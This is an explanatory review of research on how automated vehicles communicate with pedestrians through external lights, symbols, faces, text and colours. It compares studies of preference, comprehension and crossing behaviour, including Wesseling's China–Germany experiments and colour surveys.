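# Familiar signals, new designs and standards in communication between automated vehicles and pedestrians

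## How pedestrians read vehicles, and what an external interface adds

An automated vehicle performs the whole driving task under stated conditions, such as within one mapped city. Nobody inside needs to watch the road, and some of these vehicles carry nobody at all. A pedestrian at the kerb therefore cannot count on a driver to wave, nod or flash the headlights. Since the mid-2010s, carmakers, technology companies and university laboratories have proposed hundreds of lights, symbols, faces and sounds to replace the driver's signals. Some reuse familiar traffic signals, such as a walking figure or a zebra crossing, while others are new. Designers and regulators have to decide whether to build on the familiar signals, fix one new signal for every vehicle, or let manufacturers choose. That decision depends largely on how pedestrians judge when to cross today, and they mostly rely on cues other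 than the driver.

### What pedestrians go by today

Motion cues are what a vehicle's speed, distance and braking reveal about its intention. For example, a car that starts to slow well before a crossing will probably stop. Researchers also call this implicit communication. In *Road vehicles — Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* (2025), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) distinguishes implicit from explicit communication by whether an action has a purpose other than to inform. Braking is implicit because it serves to slow the car, even though it also informs anyone watching, while a wave or a flash of the headlights is explicit because its only purpose is to inform.

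*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reports how often pedestrians and drivers signalled to each other explicitly at six crossing places in Leeds, Athens and Munich in November and December 2017. Observers worked in pairs, one following the pedestrian and the other the driver, and recorded each event by voice. They logged 989 crossings and kept the 701 in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time. In these interactions they recorded no honking and two headlight flashes. Of the 475 drivers with data on hand movements, 19 (4 per cent) gestured, as did about 6 per cent of pedestrians. Nearly nine in ten pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle.

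The team dropped eye contact from the observation sheet after a pilot because observers at the roadside could not establish it with certainty. They asked 144 of the pedestrians about it instead, and about 27 per cent said that the driver had returned their gaze. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver, and in both cities people relied far more on the vehicle than on the driver. The 14 people questioned in Munich showed no such difference, but that is too small a sample to draw much from. Self-reports also miss whatever people take in without noticing.

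These roads had a speed limit of about 50 km/h, and the observers avoided rush hour. Lee and colleagues expect more gesturing on slower streets, at short distances and in deadlocks where each side waits for the other. *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this. It examined video of real driving in which drivers yielded to pedestrians, and found gestures more common in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones. Drivers gestured to settle who would go first, and pedestrians to say thank you. The result also depends on which cues researchers count. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* summarises an American study by Pipkorn and colleagues that included movement and gaze along with waving, and found that drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in 60 per cent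 of encounters.

Pedestrians usually decide whether to cross from how a vehicle moves, so the absence of a driver matters less than one might expect. Explicit signals matter mainly when the vehicle's motion leaves people in doubt. An added signal is also most likely to help in those cases, although researchers dispute whether automated vehicles need one at all.

### What designers have proposed

An external interface, known in the literature as an external human-machine interface (eHMI), is any light, display, projection or sound that an automated vehicle uses to communicate with people outside it. *Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) classified 70 proposed eHMIs along 18 dimensions, including colour, position and message. All but two included a visual element. Abstract lights and shapes appeared in 69 per cent, recognisable symbols in 29 per cent, text in 23 per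 cent and human-like features in 14 per cent, and many concepts combined several of these. Sound appeared in 29 per cent and projection onto the road in 17 per cent.

The designers agreed more about what to convey than about how to convey it. Of the 70 concepts, 45 showed that the vehicle was giving way. But the designers placed the signal variously on the windscreen, bumper, roof or grille, and no colour was standard. Among the concepts with an identifiable colour, white, green, red, blue and cyan (or turquoise) each appeared in a quarter to two-fifths. The taxonomy records ideas more than vehicles, because many of these concepts never became working prototypes.

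Research papers multiplied too. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications from 2014 to mid-2025. Hardly any appeared before 2017, but roughly 90 to 100 appeared each year from 2019 to 2024. Of the 620, 424 are about pedestrians, 73 about drivers and 51 about cyclists. The table gives the review's counts for the five main forms of external interface, with an example of each.

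| Form | Example | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Light | A cyan strip on the bumper that pulses while the vehicle gives way | 163 |
| Display | Text, symbols and emoji on the vehicles of the company Drive.ai | 153 |
| Face | Jaguar Land Rover's "virtual eyes", which imitate eye contact | 47 |
| Sound | Kia's Niro concept, with warning sounds directed at pedestrians | 44 |
| Projection | An illuminated crossing cast onto the road by Mercedes-Benz's F015 concept | 37 |

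The strip in the first row is the pulsing light band, the most common proposal. It is usually cyan and slowly brightens and dims to show that the vehicle is giving way.

The content of an interface's message varies independently of its form. An instruction message, such as "walk", tells the pedestrian what to do. Researchers call it egocentric because it takes the pedestrian's point of view. A vehicle-state message, such as "stopping", describes what the vehicle is doing and is called allocentric. A marker lamp shows only that the automated driving system is in control. In the taxonomy by Dey and colleagues, 56 per cent of concepts conveyed the vehicle's own intention and 29 per cent gave pedestrians advice or instructions. Lee and Domeyer report that ISO's guidance is against giving advice because no design can account for every context. For example, one car may display "walk" while a car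 in the next lane is not stopping.

### Familiar and novel signals

A familiar signal, such as a walking figure, a road marking or flashed headlights, is one whose meaning people already know from traffic. A novel signal has no established meaning in traffic. The standard example is the pulsing light band. People have seen cyan lights before, but they have not learned from traffic to connect one with a car that is about to stop.

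The meaning of a signal matters, and a familiar form can suggest the wrong one. One laboratory study used a bell to show that a car was yielding. Some participants found it friendly, but others thought of level crossings and alarms, and one had to keep reminding themselves that the bell meant the car was stopping. Another participant objected to the pulsing light because blinking suggested a warning. When a signal is borrowed from traffic, people bring their existing associations to it, including ones the designer doesn't want. A zebra crossing projected by a car is an intermediate case, because the pattern is well known but people learned it from crossings painted in a fixed place on the road.

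Few studies focus on familiarity. Tran and colleagues found only 13 publications, about 2 per cent of the 620, on exposure, a heading that covers familiarity, novelty and how widespread external interfaces are. This is probably an undercount of the relevant evidence, since an experiment that compares a known symbol with a light band could easily appear under "display" or "light". Still, researchers have produced many new signals and done little to study what happens once people have met one several times.

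### Law, technical standards and common practice

Standardisation means fixing a signal's form, or its limits, for all vehicles. Governments can do this by law. UN Regulation No. 149, for instance, allows vehicles to project symbols onto the road only in white, but does not prescribe their shapes. Older rules on vehicle lamps, such as the American federal standard FMVSS 108, also limit colour and flashing, although their drafters did not have automated vehicles in mind.

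Expert bodies write technical standards, which companies follow voluntarily unless a law or contract makes them binding. SAE International, the engineering society that defined the commonly used levels of driving automation, has a recommended practice for marker lamps. The 2025 ISO guidance is looser still. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and its introduction describes it as support for future standardisation. According to Lee and Domeyer, ISO advises that any external signal should agree with the vehicle's motion and that designers should use no more than three messages. The guidance takes no position on whether vehicles should have such signals.

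The remaining route to a standard is common practice, where enough designers make the same choice that others copy it. Light has already become the default in research, and the 2020 taxonomy noted a drift towards cyan or turquoise. Designers don't have to follow common practice, and a single large manufacturer can break it by choosing something else. People who call for "a standard" may have any of these routes in mind, and some are much harder to reverse than others.

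### Preference, comprehension and behaviour

Studies use at least three measures of whether a signal works. Preference is what people say they like. Comprehension is whether they can tell what a signal means, ideally before anyone has explained it. Behaviour is what they do at the kerb, and a common measure of it is crossing initiation time, the time from the opening of a gap in traffic to the pedestrian's first step into the road. A signal can do well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, a pedestrian may like a smiling radiator grille without knowing that the smile means "stopping", or may understand a light band and still wait for the car to slow.

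A video experiment from 2024 shows how far the measures can diverge. In *Multi-Modal eHMIs*, Dey, Senan and colleagues showed 29 university students and staff 48 clips of a Toyota Prius approaching at 50 km/h on an empty, straight road. The car had up to three signals. A cyan light band glowed steadily while the car drove on and pulsed when it was going to yield. A bell rang only when the car was yielding. A low drone fell in pitch as the car slowed. The eight conditions covered every combination of these signals, including none. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how willing they were to cross at each moment.

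When the car yielded, people were more willing to cross with any signal than with none, and the seven signal conditions did not differ detectably from one another. In interviews afterwards, however, 12 participants said they liked the bell and five disliked it. Nine liked the drone, which one called intuitive, and 13 did not, finding it "ominous" or "irritating". Seven had trouble with the light, mostly with seeing whether it was pulsing. Fourteen found all three together unpleasant. These preferences largely offset one another across the group. The bell ranked first on average, ahead of the light and the drone, but the ranking fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.073).

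The experiment compared signals that participants had already learned. Before each set of clips the experimenter explained what the signal meant, and participants were told at the outset that they could always trust it. The study therefore leaves out the first encounter, where a familiar signal ought to have its advantage. Twenty-nine participants are also too few to rule out small differences, and they rated their willingness to cross on a slider, which is not quite the same as stepping into the road. For these reasons, the results do not show that any signal will do, or that manufacturers may as well choose the most pleasant one.

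One part of the experiment helps show what a signal can add to a car's motion. In some clips the car slowed from 50 to 20 km/h, then drove past without stopping. With no signal, people became more willing to cross as the car slowed, because they thought it was yielding, then abruptly less willing when it kept coming. This misreading was weaker when signals showed that the car was not giving way. However, only the combination of all three signals differed reliably from no signal, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

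### What the usual methods can show

Video shows every participant exactly the same vehicle approach at little cost. It also removes all danger, which may make people bolder than they would be on a street. Dey and colleagues defend the method by citing a comparison by Fuest and colleagues, in which the rate of critical crossings on video came within 1 per cent of the rate on a real road. That comparison concerned how a vehicle drives, so it only indirectly supports findings about lights and sounds.

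In virtual reality, usually through a headset, people can take actual steps, which researchers can time. Researchers can also stage failures that would be unsafe to stage in traffic. In an experiment that Lee and Domeyer describe, Lau and colleagues put a yielding signal on vehicles that did not yield. Three of 31 participants crossed unsafely, but nobody did so when the vehicle carried no signal or one that showed only its automated status. The unsafe crossings are examples of overtrust, which means relying on a signal more than its reliability warrants, for example by stepping out without checking that the vehicle is slowing. Three people are too few to estimate a rate. However, the same signal had produced the earliest crossings and the highest trust in the experiment, so researchers who measured only those would have judged it a success.

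In hidden-driver studies, which researchers call "Wizard of Oz" studies, a person drives a real car while disguised, often as an empty seat, so that the car appears to drive itself. The motion and the surroundings are real, but the researchers cannot let the car fail to brake. People may also not notice that the car seems to have no driver. In a German study by Harkin and colleagues, only 18.7 per cent of pedestrians and cyclists identified the car as automated, and in a Dutch study by Berge and colleagues, 30 per cent of cyclists noticed the missing driver unprompted.

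Findings on external interfaces seem to depend partly on the study method. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier review by Rouchitsas and Alm, who observed that virtual reality studies tend to clearly favour external interfaces, while physical prototypes and hidden-driver studies give mixed results. Realism may not fully explain this difference. Laboratory studies mostly record reaction times and errors, whereas studies in real traffic often rely on ratings, so some of the apparent conflict may reflect a difference between what people do and what they say they like.

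## Traffic signs and road markings compared with faces and moving dots

*Teaching Cars How to Speak Human* (Wesseling, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, compared signals taken from traffic signs and road markings with a smiling face and a cluster of moving dots. From virtual-reality tests in China and Germany, Wesseling concluded that people in both countries find the traffic-based signals more intuitive and accept them more readily. Participants' rankings support this conclusion, but their ratings in the pedestrian's role support it only for a walking figure. They rated that figure highly, but not the other traffic-based designs.

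### Learned and instinctive signals

Wesseling starts from two explanations of why people might understand a signal at first sight. One is that they have learned it. The colour red has no inherent connection with stopping, but drivers know the rule so well that they respond at once, and people generally process information faster and more accurately in familiar settings. The weakness of learned signals is that they depend on experience, which differs between road users in Beijing and Berlin.

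The other explanation is instinct, since people recognise a smile and notice movement without any traffic education. They also tend to see things that move together as belonging together, which Gestalt psychologists call common fate. If these abilities are universal, a signal that uses them should work in any country. Wesseling acknowledges some doubt about this even for faces, because people read the expressions of members of their own culture more accurately.

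Three of her five designs were based on signals already used in traffic. One, Signs, showed a pedestrian symbol with moving legs, or an arrow when the message was for a driver. Echo imitated road markings, such as the stripes of a crosswalk, in a rolling animation. Minimal extended the lights that cars already have, such as turn indicators, into a simple pattern that moved sideways.

The remaining two relied on instinct. Swarm was a cluster of dots that moved in the direction the pedestrian would walk or the car would turn, and quickly spread and contracted to attract attention. Retina consisted of two eyes and a mouth that changed from a neutral expression to a smile. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) describes an earlier concept with a smile, by the company Semcon. Semcon's car shows a straight line for a mouth while it drives, and smiles once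 it has detected a pedestrian and begun to slow down.

The participants were 35 people in China and 42 in Germany, drawn from consumer panels. Each wore a headset that showed a virtual Beijing or Berlin. As pedestrians, they crossed at a crosswalk in front of an automated vehicle that braked from 50 km/h to a stop. The signal came on when the vehicle began braking. As drivers, they waited at a junction without the right of way while an automated vehicle approached and prepared to turn. They pressed a key when they were ready to go.

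Every participant saw all five designs, and a vehicle with no interface, in both roles. After each one, they rated how intuitive it was, how well it helped them understand the vehicle, how safe it made them feel and whether it would make them accept automated vehicles sooner, and at the end they ranked the designs. The table gives the mean ranks, where 1 is best, and the intuitiveness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

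| Design | Mean rank | Intuitiveness, as pedestrians | Intuitiveness, as drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 1.72 | 6.19 | 5.82 |
| Echo (road markings) | 2.04 | 4.99 | 6.23 |
| Retina (smiling face) | 2.99 | 5.63 | 4.97 |
| Minimal (extended vehicle lights) | 4.24 | 5.08 | 5.01 |
| Swarm (moving dots) | 4.43 | 4.86 | 3.77 |
| No interface | 5.59 | 4.71 | 5.09 |

Signs and Echo both ranked reliably ahead of the face, but did not differ reliably from each other. The order was almost the same in China and Germany, except that Chinese participants ranked the dots slightly ahead of the extended lights and Germans did the opposite, neither by a reliable margin. This agreement is the best evidence for Wesseling's conclusion, because participants from two such different traffic cultures would probably disagree more if learned signals depended heavily on local experience.

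### How far the results favour signals from traffic

The Minimal design does not fit the theory well. Wesseling counts it as a learned signal because it extended lights that pedestrians and drivers already know, yet it ranked fourth, below the face, and its ratings did not differ reliably from those for a vehicle with no interface. Recognisability would explain the ranking just as well, since the top three designs show a person, a road marking or a face, while the bottom two show abstract patterns. Perhaps a sideways-moving light no longer reminds people of a turn indicator, or perhaps it does but they still can't tell what a turn indicator has to do with letting them cross.

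The designs did not fully separate learned signals from instinctive ones either. Wesseling sensibly used green, white and orange in all five so that colour would not distort the comparison, but this meant that the face and the dots also had colours people know from traffic.

Echo ranked second largely because of drivers, who rated its road markings above every other design. Pedestrians rated the markings only slightly above no interface, and that difference was not reliable. German pedestrians gave them just 4.29. The published ranks combine the two roles, so a reader who saw only the ranks would wrongly conclude that pedestrians liked the markings. Pedestrians may have been indifferent because they were already standing at a crosswalk, so a picture of another one on the bumper added little.

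The dots also did worst among drivers, who found them less intuitive than no interface. Pedestrians rated the dots and no interface about the same. People still ranked the dots above no interface at the end. When comparing everything side by side, they may have felt that some signal must be better than none.

The smiling face did better with pedestrians than its third place suggests. They rated it below the signs on all four questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The signs may well have a modest advantage that a test with 77 participants could not confirm, but the experiment gives little support for choosing a sign over a face on a vehicle that addresses pedestrians.

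Chinese participants did not rate any design reliably higher than a vehicle with no interface. This is partly because they gave everything high ratings, including 5.43 out of 7 for the intuitiveness of the vehicle with no interface, which left little room for even a good signal to score higher. When they had to rank the options, they put no interface clearly last. They therefore did have preferences, although it is hard to tell how much these mattered to them.

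There is less evidence about behaviour. Wesseling did not record how long pedestrians took to decide, because navigating virtual reality already demanded mental effort. She did record drivers' decision times, but her text and table contradict each other about which country's drivers were faster. Every design shortened the average decision time in one group, from 6.27 seconds to between 4.28 and 4.70 seconds, but none made a reliable difference in the other.

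The table labels the group that sped up as Chinese, but Wesseling writes in the text that Chinese drivers took 2.20 seconds longer on average than Germans, which would make that group German. Chinese drivers were also slower in her previous experiment, so the table's labels may be swapped. In either case, the designs did not differ reliably within the group that sped up. The moving dots, which drivers disliked, helped them about as much as the signs did. The statistics for decision time also imply about 105 participants, not the 77 described in the chapter.

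The headset also recorded how long people faced the vehicle, although it tracked their heads, not their eyes. Pedestrians faced the vehicle reliably longer with Echo and Minimal, which both came from traffic, than with no interface. Signs caused no reliable increase. Wesseling suggests that the longer times may reflect distraction or extra mental effort.

The German group was 88 per cent male, with only five women, while the Chinese group was almost evenly split, so differences between the countries could partly be due to gender. The ratings also do not measure comprehension, because the vehicle always gave way in the pedestrian scene and participants never had to work out from the signal alone whether it would stop.

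### Symbols and faces in China and Germany

Chapter 3 of the dissertation reports an earlier experiment with 30 people in China and 29 in Germany, in the same two roles of pedestrian and driver. It compared symbols, a smiling face, a coloured light strip, a white light strip, and rising and falling tones. The symbol was a walking figure for pedestrians and road markings that swept towards one side for drivers. Averaged over both roles, German participants rated the symbols far more intuitive than the face, at 6.09 against 4.41 out of 7. Chinese participants rated the face slightly higher, at 6.27 against 6.02 for the symbols.

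At first sight this suggests a cultural divide, with Germans preferring signs and Chinese people preferring faces. Separating the roles changes the picture.

| Group | Role | Symbol | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Pedestrian | 6.13 | 6.20 |
| China | Driver | 5.90 | 6.33 |
| Germany | Pedestrian | 6.11 | 5.37 |
| Germany | Driver | 6.07 | 3.44 |

Germans disliked the face mostly as drivers, rating it even lower than no interface (3.74). The scene may explain some of this, since a driver waiting at a junction wants to know which way the other car will go, and sweeping road markings can show that better than a smile, which can't show it at all. This can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese drivers faced the same problem and didn't seem to mind, but it is a reason not to read the German average as a judgment of faces for pedestrians. In chapter 4, too, Germans rated the face higher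 as pedestrians (5.52) than as drivers (4.40).

The Chinese preference for faces is weaker still. The difference was not statistically reliable, and it reversed in chapter 4, where the Chinese participants rated the signs above the face and ranked them reliably higher. The two experiments used different drawings, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But they are not enough to justify putting faces on cars in China and symbols on cars in Germany.

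Comparing raw scores between the two countries is risky. In chapter 3, a vehicle with no interface scored 5.32 for intuitiveness in China and 2.80 in Germany. Wesseling suggests that greater familiarity with technology, different attitudes to risk, or politeness and a reluctance to criticise may explain the higher Chinese scores. If people in the two countries use the scale differently, researchers can still compare designs within each country, but not scores between countries.

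This experiment also shows that people's ratings may be a poor guide to their behaviour. The rising tone was the only signal that made drivers decide reliably faster than they did with no interface, by about half a second, but they found it much less intuitive than the symbol. Wesseling recommends symbols as the common basis for all countries, as part of a larger proposal for shared hardware and locally adapted software. Her two experiments make a reasonable case for showing pedestrians a walking figure. Neither shows that the figure worked because it was familiar, since it also clearly depicted what the pedestrian wanted to do.

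### A face on a real road

Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, tested a face outside the laboratory in a three-day hidden-driver study with a Nissan Leaf on the University of Nottingham campus. Cameras recorded 520 pedestrians at three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point, and 64 people answered a survey.

The face appeared on a panel at the front of the car, and its eyes moved from side to side. When somebody was waiting to cross, it smiled and a speech bubble appeared with the words "I'm giving way". The team compared the face with a picture of a car with the words "giving way", and with a strip of light above the windscreen that imitated a single eye and blinked to show the car would yield. On some circuits the car displayed nothing.

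People liked the face best, at 4.1 out of 5, against 3.7 for the picture of a car and 3.6 for the single eye, but these differences were not statistically reliable. The face and the car picture were about equally clear, with positive answers from 15 of 23 people for the face and 14 of 23 for the car, while 15 of 18 people found the single eye unclear. More people trusted the car picture (16 of 23) than the face (12 of 23). People may therefore have liked the face without finding it more convincing than a plainer sign. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) calls the comparison between human-like and other designs unresolved, and cites studies in which human-like designs did not significantly increase trust.

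Pedestrians looked at the car for an average of 2.9 seconds when it displayed a face and 1.9 seconds when it displayed nothing. They also took longer to cross, 8.5 seconds compared with 7.6. Large and colleagues attributed this to curiosity rather than confusion, which is plausible because some people stopped to take photographs. But extra time in the road is not a benefit, and the curiosity would probably fade if such cars became common.

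Few pedestrians used the displays to decide whether to cross. Of the 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 noticed a display before deciding, and 10 said it influenced them. When the researchers asked what had mattered most, about 80 per cent of the answers concerned the car's speed, distance or position. Almost all the pedestrians who were filmed crossed in front of the car, whatever it displayed.

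The study also cannot isolate the effect of a face, because both designs that people found clear included words and sat at the front of the car, while the single eye had no words and sat above the windscreen. Large and colleagues intended the three designs as examples of different approaches, not as a controlled comparison, and none was a traffic symbol. Two-thirds of the survey respondents were aged 18 to 24, and all had chosen to take part. The results show that a talking, smiling car can please students on a campus, but not whether it would do better than a walking figure.

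### Signals borrowed from animals

Animals signal threat and submission without words, which suggested that cars might use similar signals without needing to explain them. In *Bio-inspired intent communication for automated vehicles*, Oudshoorn, de Winter and colleagues (2021) tested three designs based on this idea. One car rose by 15 cm when it was not going to stop and sank by 15 cm when it was, much as an octopus raises its head to threaten and lowers it to submit. Another opened wide flaps on its sides and roof when it would not yield, like an elephant spreading its ears. A third changed the colour of its whole body, to yellow with black spots as a warning and to white with black spots when it yielded. The warning pattern was based partly on poison dart frogs.

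The researchers compared these with a light bar that turned green or red, a display reading "walk" or "don't walk", and a car with no interface. Participants watched 60 short videos online and held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. The car yielded in half of the videos and drove past in the others, so this experiment could reveal misunderstandings that Wesseling's pedestrian scene could not. The team excluded 859 of the 2,000 people who finished, mostly for duplicate or unusable records and for finishing too fast, which left 1,141 participants from 63 countries.

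People rated how intuitively each car signalled them to cross on a scale from 0 to 100. The light bar scored 88.8, the text 81.1, the colour change 63.1, the change in height 56.0, the flaps 49.9 and the car with no interface 37.1. Their use of the key largely agreed with their ratings. Oudshoorn and colleagues attribute the success of the light bar and the text to principles already established in traffic, which make the signals easier to remember and to connect with an action.

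The colour change was a partial exception to this pattern. When the car was not going to yield, or was about to drive off again, people responded to the colour change about as well as to the text. They also ranked it slightly clearer than the text. The colour covered the whole car and switched instantly, so it was hard to miss. Oudshoorn and colleagues think it also helped that colour is a common signal in traffic. A striking signal can apparently make up for some lack of familiarity, at least when the message is a warning.

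The order of the designs was consistent across countries, with the light bar and text at the top and no interface at the bottom. This supports the idea of a common signal more strongly than Wesseling's two-country comparison does, although about 41 per cent of the participants lived in Venezuela. The experiment is less persuasive as a test of instinct, because humans did not evolve to communicate with octopuses and have no obvious reason to read a car that sinks by 15 cm as submissive.

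Later work on animal signals met the same difficulty. In *TailCue*, Li, Gui and colleagues (2025) fitted a robotic tail to a car and a delivery robot, and gave it movements meant to express emotions such as happiness and fear. The 21 people who watched videos of the tail did not consistently recognise the emotions. The researchers had already found that zoologists disagreed about a cat's rapidly flicking tail, which some read as anxiety and others as a sign that the cat is about to attack. Pedestrians therefore can't be expected to interpret a tail on a car.

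### Whether a face counts as familiar

A face is probably the most familiar thing anybody has put on a car, though Wesseling treats it as the alternative to a familiar signal. Rouchitsas and Alm argue in *Ghost on the Windshield* (2022) that faces are more familiar than light patterns. They write that neither social life nor traffic has prepared people to associate a light pattern with a meaning, whereas pedestrians can interpret a face using what they have learned from dealing with other people.

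They think most earlier faces performed poorly because designers used crude drawings and usually put them on the grille, bonnet, headlights or roof, where people don't look for a driver. Their design puts a lifelike, computer-generated head on the windscreen. The head nods when the car is going to yield, and shakes or looks angry or surprised when the car is not.

Participants received no explanation beforehand, and most of these expressions led them to the right decision about crossing. However, they saw only the head on a monitor and had to imagine the approaching car. A nod from behind a windscreen is also much closer to what drivers do than a grin displayed on a bumper, so the success of one is weak evidence about the other.

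Pedestrians may recognise a smile on a car without knowing whether it means that the car is stopping, that it has detected somebody or only that the manufacturer wanted a friendly-looking car. Oudshoorn and colleagues cite an experiment by De Clercq and colleagues in which a smile improved people's crossing decisions, but only after some training. They also cite one by Mahadevan and colleagues in which participants found an animated face ambiguous. A smile that signals "I am giving way" is therefore better described as a novel signal made from a familiar image. Nodding is harder to classify, because some drivers do nod to let people cross.

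Pedestrians know the walking figure from traffic lights, but a traffic light also holds back the other lanes, which a single car cannot do. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study with deaf and hard-of-hearing people, advises against traffic-style symbols on vehicles until public campaigns or new regulations have prepared pedestrians, who may otherwise mistake the symbols for real traffic signs.

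## Words, walking figures and traffic-light colours on vehicles

Most of the familiar signals available to designers are found at light-controlled crossings: the word "walk", the walking figure, the raised hand, the white stripes, and the colours green and red. People understand all of these at the roadside, but less reliably on the front of a car. Words work well for people who can read them. Colours cause more confusion, because pedestrians disagree about who a coloured light on a car is meant for.

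### What people understand at first sight

The early tests were mostly quick online surveys. Fridman, Mehler and colleagues (2017), in *To Walk or Not to Walk*, showed 200 online workers, most of them in the United States and India, a photograph of a car approaching a crossing without traffic lights. Design students had drawn 30 animated signals for the car, including words, walking figures and a raised hand. Participants saw each signal without explanation and said whether it was safe to cross.

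The students intended 20 of the designs to mean that people could walk. Only six of these were interpreted correctly by at least 80 per cent of participants, and none by all of them. For eight of the 20, more than half the participants were unsure or thought they should stay where they were. The two "don't walk" designs generally did better, though they also misled some people. Fridman and colleagues regard these results as close to a best case, since their participants had a reason to look carefully and presumably weren't on the phone.

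Carmakers' own concepts ranked similarly. Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2019), in *Survey on eHMI concepts*, asked 1,466 people in 72 countries to rate the clarity of 28 pictures, films and patent drawings that companies had published. Respondents generally rated designs with words as the clearest. A film of a small Daimler car that displayed "go ahead" and a pair of animated eyes scored highest, at 4.43 out of 5. The highest-rated design without words was a film of the Mercedes-Benz car that projects a zebra crossing, at 4.33. Respondents found light strips and light bars relatively unclear, and some took them for sensors scanning the road.

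The two winning films had an advantage, however, because both showed a pedestrian walking across in front of the car, so viewers could work out the meaning from the pedestrian and ignore the signal. The survey is therefore better evidence that abstract lights confuse people than that a projected crossing would be clear to somebody standing alone at the kerb. An experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, also from 2019, supports the finding about words. Participants found text the least ambiguous of the signals tested and needed no time to learn it.

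Participants in a smaller survey in China also favoured words. Guo, Yuan and colleagues interviewed 90 people for *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles from Pedestrians' Perspective* (2022) and kept 85 responses. Participants watched animations of a car braking from 30 km/h to a stop at a zebra crossing and rated six kinds of signal from 1 to 5. Text scored 4.09 and text with a symbol 3.86. Symbols alone scored 3.05, a design based on traffic lights 2.99, arrows 2.65, and a tick or cross 2.51. The last four did not differ reliably.

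The survey's best-known figure is that 68.5 per cent of participants would feel safer crossing if the car's signal had green, text, symbols or moving elements. This figure combines four features, so it doesn't show which of them people wanted. In their open answers, participants mentioned text 52 times, green 48 times, moving elements 32 times and symbols 31 times. They mentioned traffic lights only eight times, so they apparently liked the colour of a traffic light much more than the idea of putting one on a car.

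Participants in *Vehicle-To-Pedestrian Communication Feedback Module* (Schmidt-Wolf and Feil-Seifer, 2022) preferred symbols to text, lights and projections. Wesseling's participants also rated the walking figure highly, although none of her designs used words. Older research on road signs may partly explain why studies disagree about text and symbols. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues' summary, people can make out a pictogram from further away than text, but they take longer to interpret an unfamiliar one and make more mistakes. Surveys that show a car at close range, for as long as the participant likes, don't test the main weakness of text, which is that it is harder to read from a distance.

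Pedestrians may also ignore a clear signal. Fridman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Clamann and colleagues used a mock automated van and a large screen that showed a walking figure with or without a diagonal line through it. Many participants thought automated vehicles would need displays, but most seemed to ignore this one and judged the van's distance and speed, as pedestrians do with any other vehicle.

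### Whom a green light addresses

A green or red lamp on the front of a car is ambiguous because pedestrians can reasonably read it either as an instruction to them or as information about the car. If a green lamp comes on as a car approaches a crossing without traffic lights, one pedestrian may treat it like the green figure at a crossing and walk, while another may treat it like a brake light or turn indicator, conclude that the car is going, and wait.

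| Lamp on the car | Read as an instruction to the pedestrian | Read as a statement about the car |
|---|---|---|
| Green | "You may go": the pedestrian crosses | "I am going": the pedestrian waits |
| Red | "You must stop": the pedestrian waits | "I am stopping": the pedestrian crosses |

Some of these misunderstandings are much more dangerous than others. A pedestrian who misreads a green lamp that means the car is giving way just waits in front of a stopping car. But if the lamp is red to tell people to wait, or green to show that the car is driving on, a pedestrian who misreads it expects the car to brake and may step out in front of it. Pedestrians would often realise their mistake in time from the car's speed, but the lamp would still have made their decision harder.

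A traffic light avoids this confusion largely through its position. It stands in a fixed place and has separate lamps facing drivers and pedestrians, so drivers can have red while pedestrians have green, and each group knows which light applies to them. A car's lamp moves with the car and faces everybody ahead of it, including people on both kerbs, cyclists and oncoming drivers.

Carmakers have used the colours in opposite ways. In a Jaguar Land Rover film that Bazilinskyy and colleagues included in their survey, the vehicle's front sides glow green as it approaches and turn red as it stops for a pedestrian. In the Mercedes-Benz film, the projected crossing changes from white to green when the pedestrian can go. Each scheme is consistent, but someone who learned the colours from one car would misread the other.

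Designers also cannot count on people to choose the intended reading. In 2017, Zhang, Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin tested a light strip that was green and still when the car was waiting, and red and fast-moving when it was driving. They meant the colours to work like a pedestrian signal, but participants associated the still green light with a moving car and the moving red light with a stopping one.

### Green, red and cyan compared

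Larger experiments suggest that most people read a colour as if it applied to them. In a second survey, Bazilinskyy and colleagues showed 1,319 people a photograph of a car with a small display below its number plate. The display was in green, white or red, and had one of four messages or no words. The table shows the percentage who said they would feel safe to cross when the message implied that they could, or when there was no message.

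| Display | Green | White | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk" | 85.6 | 80.7 | 63.8 |
| "Will stop" | 69.5 | 66.2 | 56.9 |
| No words | 24.7 | 14.7 | 19.6 |

The words mattered far more than the colour. Even a red "will stop" display persuaded more than twice as many people as a green display without words. But a red "walk" persuaded over 20% fewer people than a green one, probably because the colour contradicted the word. When a display had no words, about a quarter of participants weren't sure what to do, and one asked, "For whom is red?"

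Small differences in these figures deserve little weight, because 17 to 20 per cent of participants said they would feel safe crossing even when the display read "don't walk" or "won't stop", whatever its colour. Some may have trusted the driver visible in the photograph, and others may not have understood the English or may have tended to answer yes regardless of the question.

Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2020) then tested 729 colours in *External Human-Machine Interfaces*. Each online participant saw a random 100 of them, shown as a plain panel on the bumper of the same car, and rated how intuitive each colour was as a signal, from 0 to 100. In one experiment, 1,444 people rated the colours for "please cross the road". In another, 1,326 people rated them for "please do NOT cross the road".

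For "please cross", shades close to pure green had median ratings of about 90, pure cyan had 55, and reds scored below 20. For "do not cross", the highest-rated reds reached 89, but participants disagreed widely about both red and green. Most shades of green had medians of 20 to 30, higher than one would expect if everybody thought of a traffic light, and a few reached 40 or even 60. Among the 871 people who completed both experiments, many considered red intuitive for "do not cross", but a sizeable group chose green.

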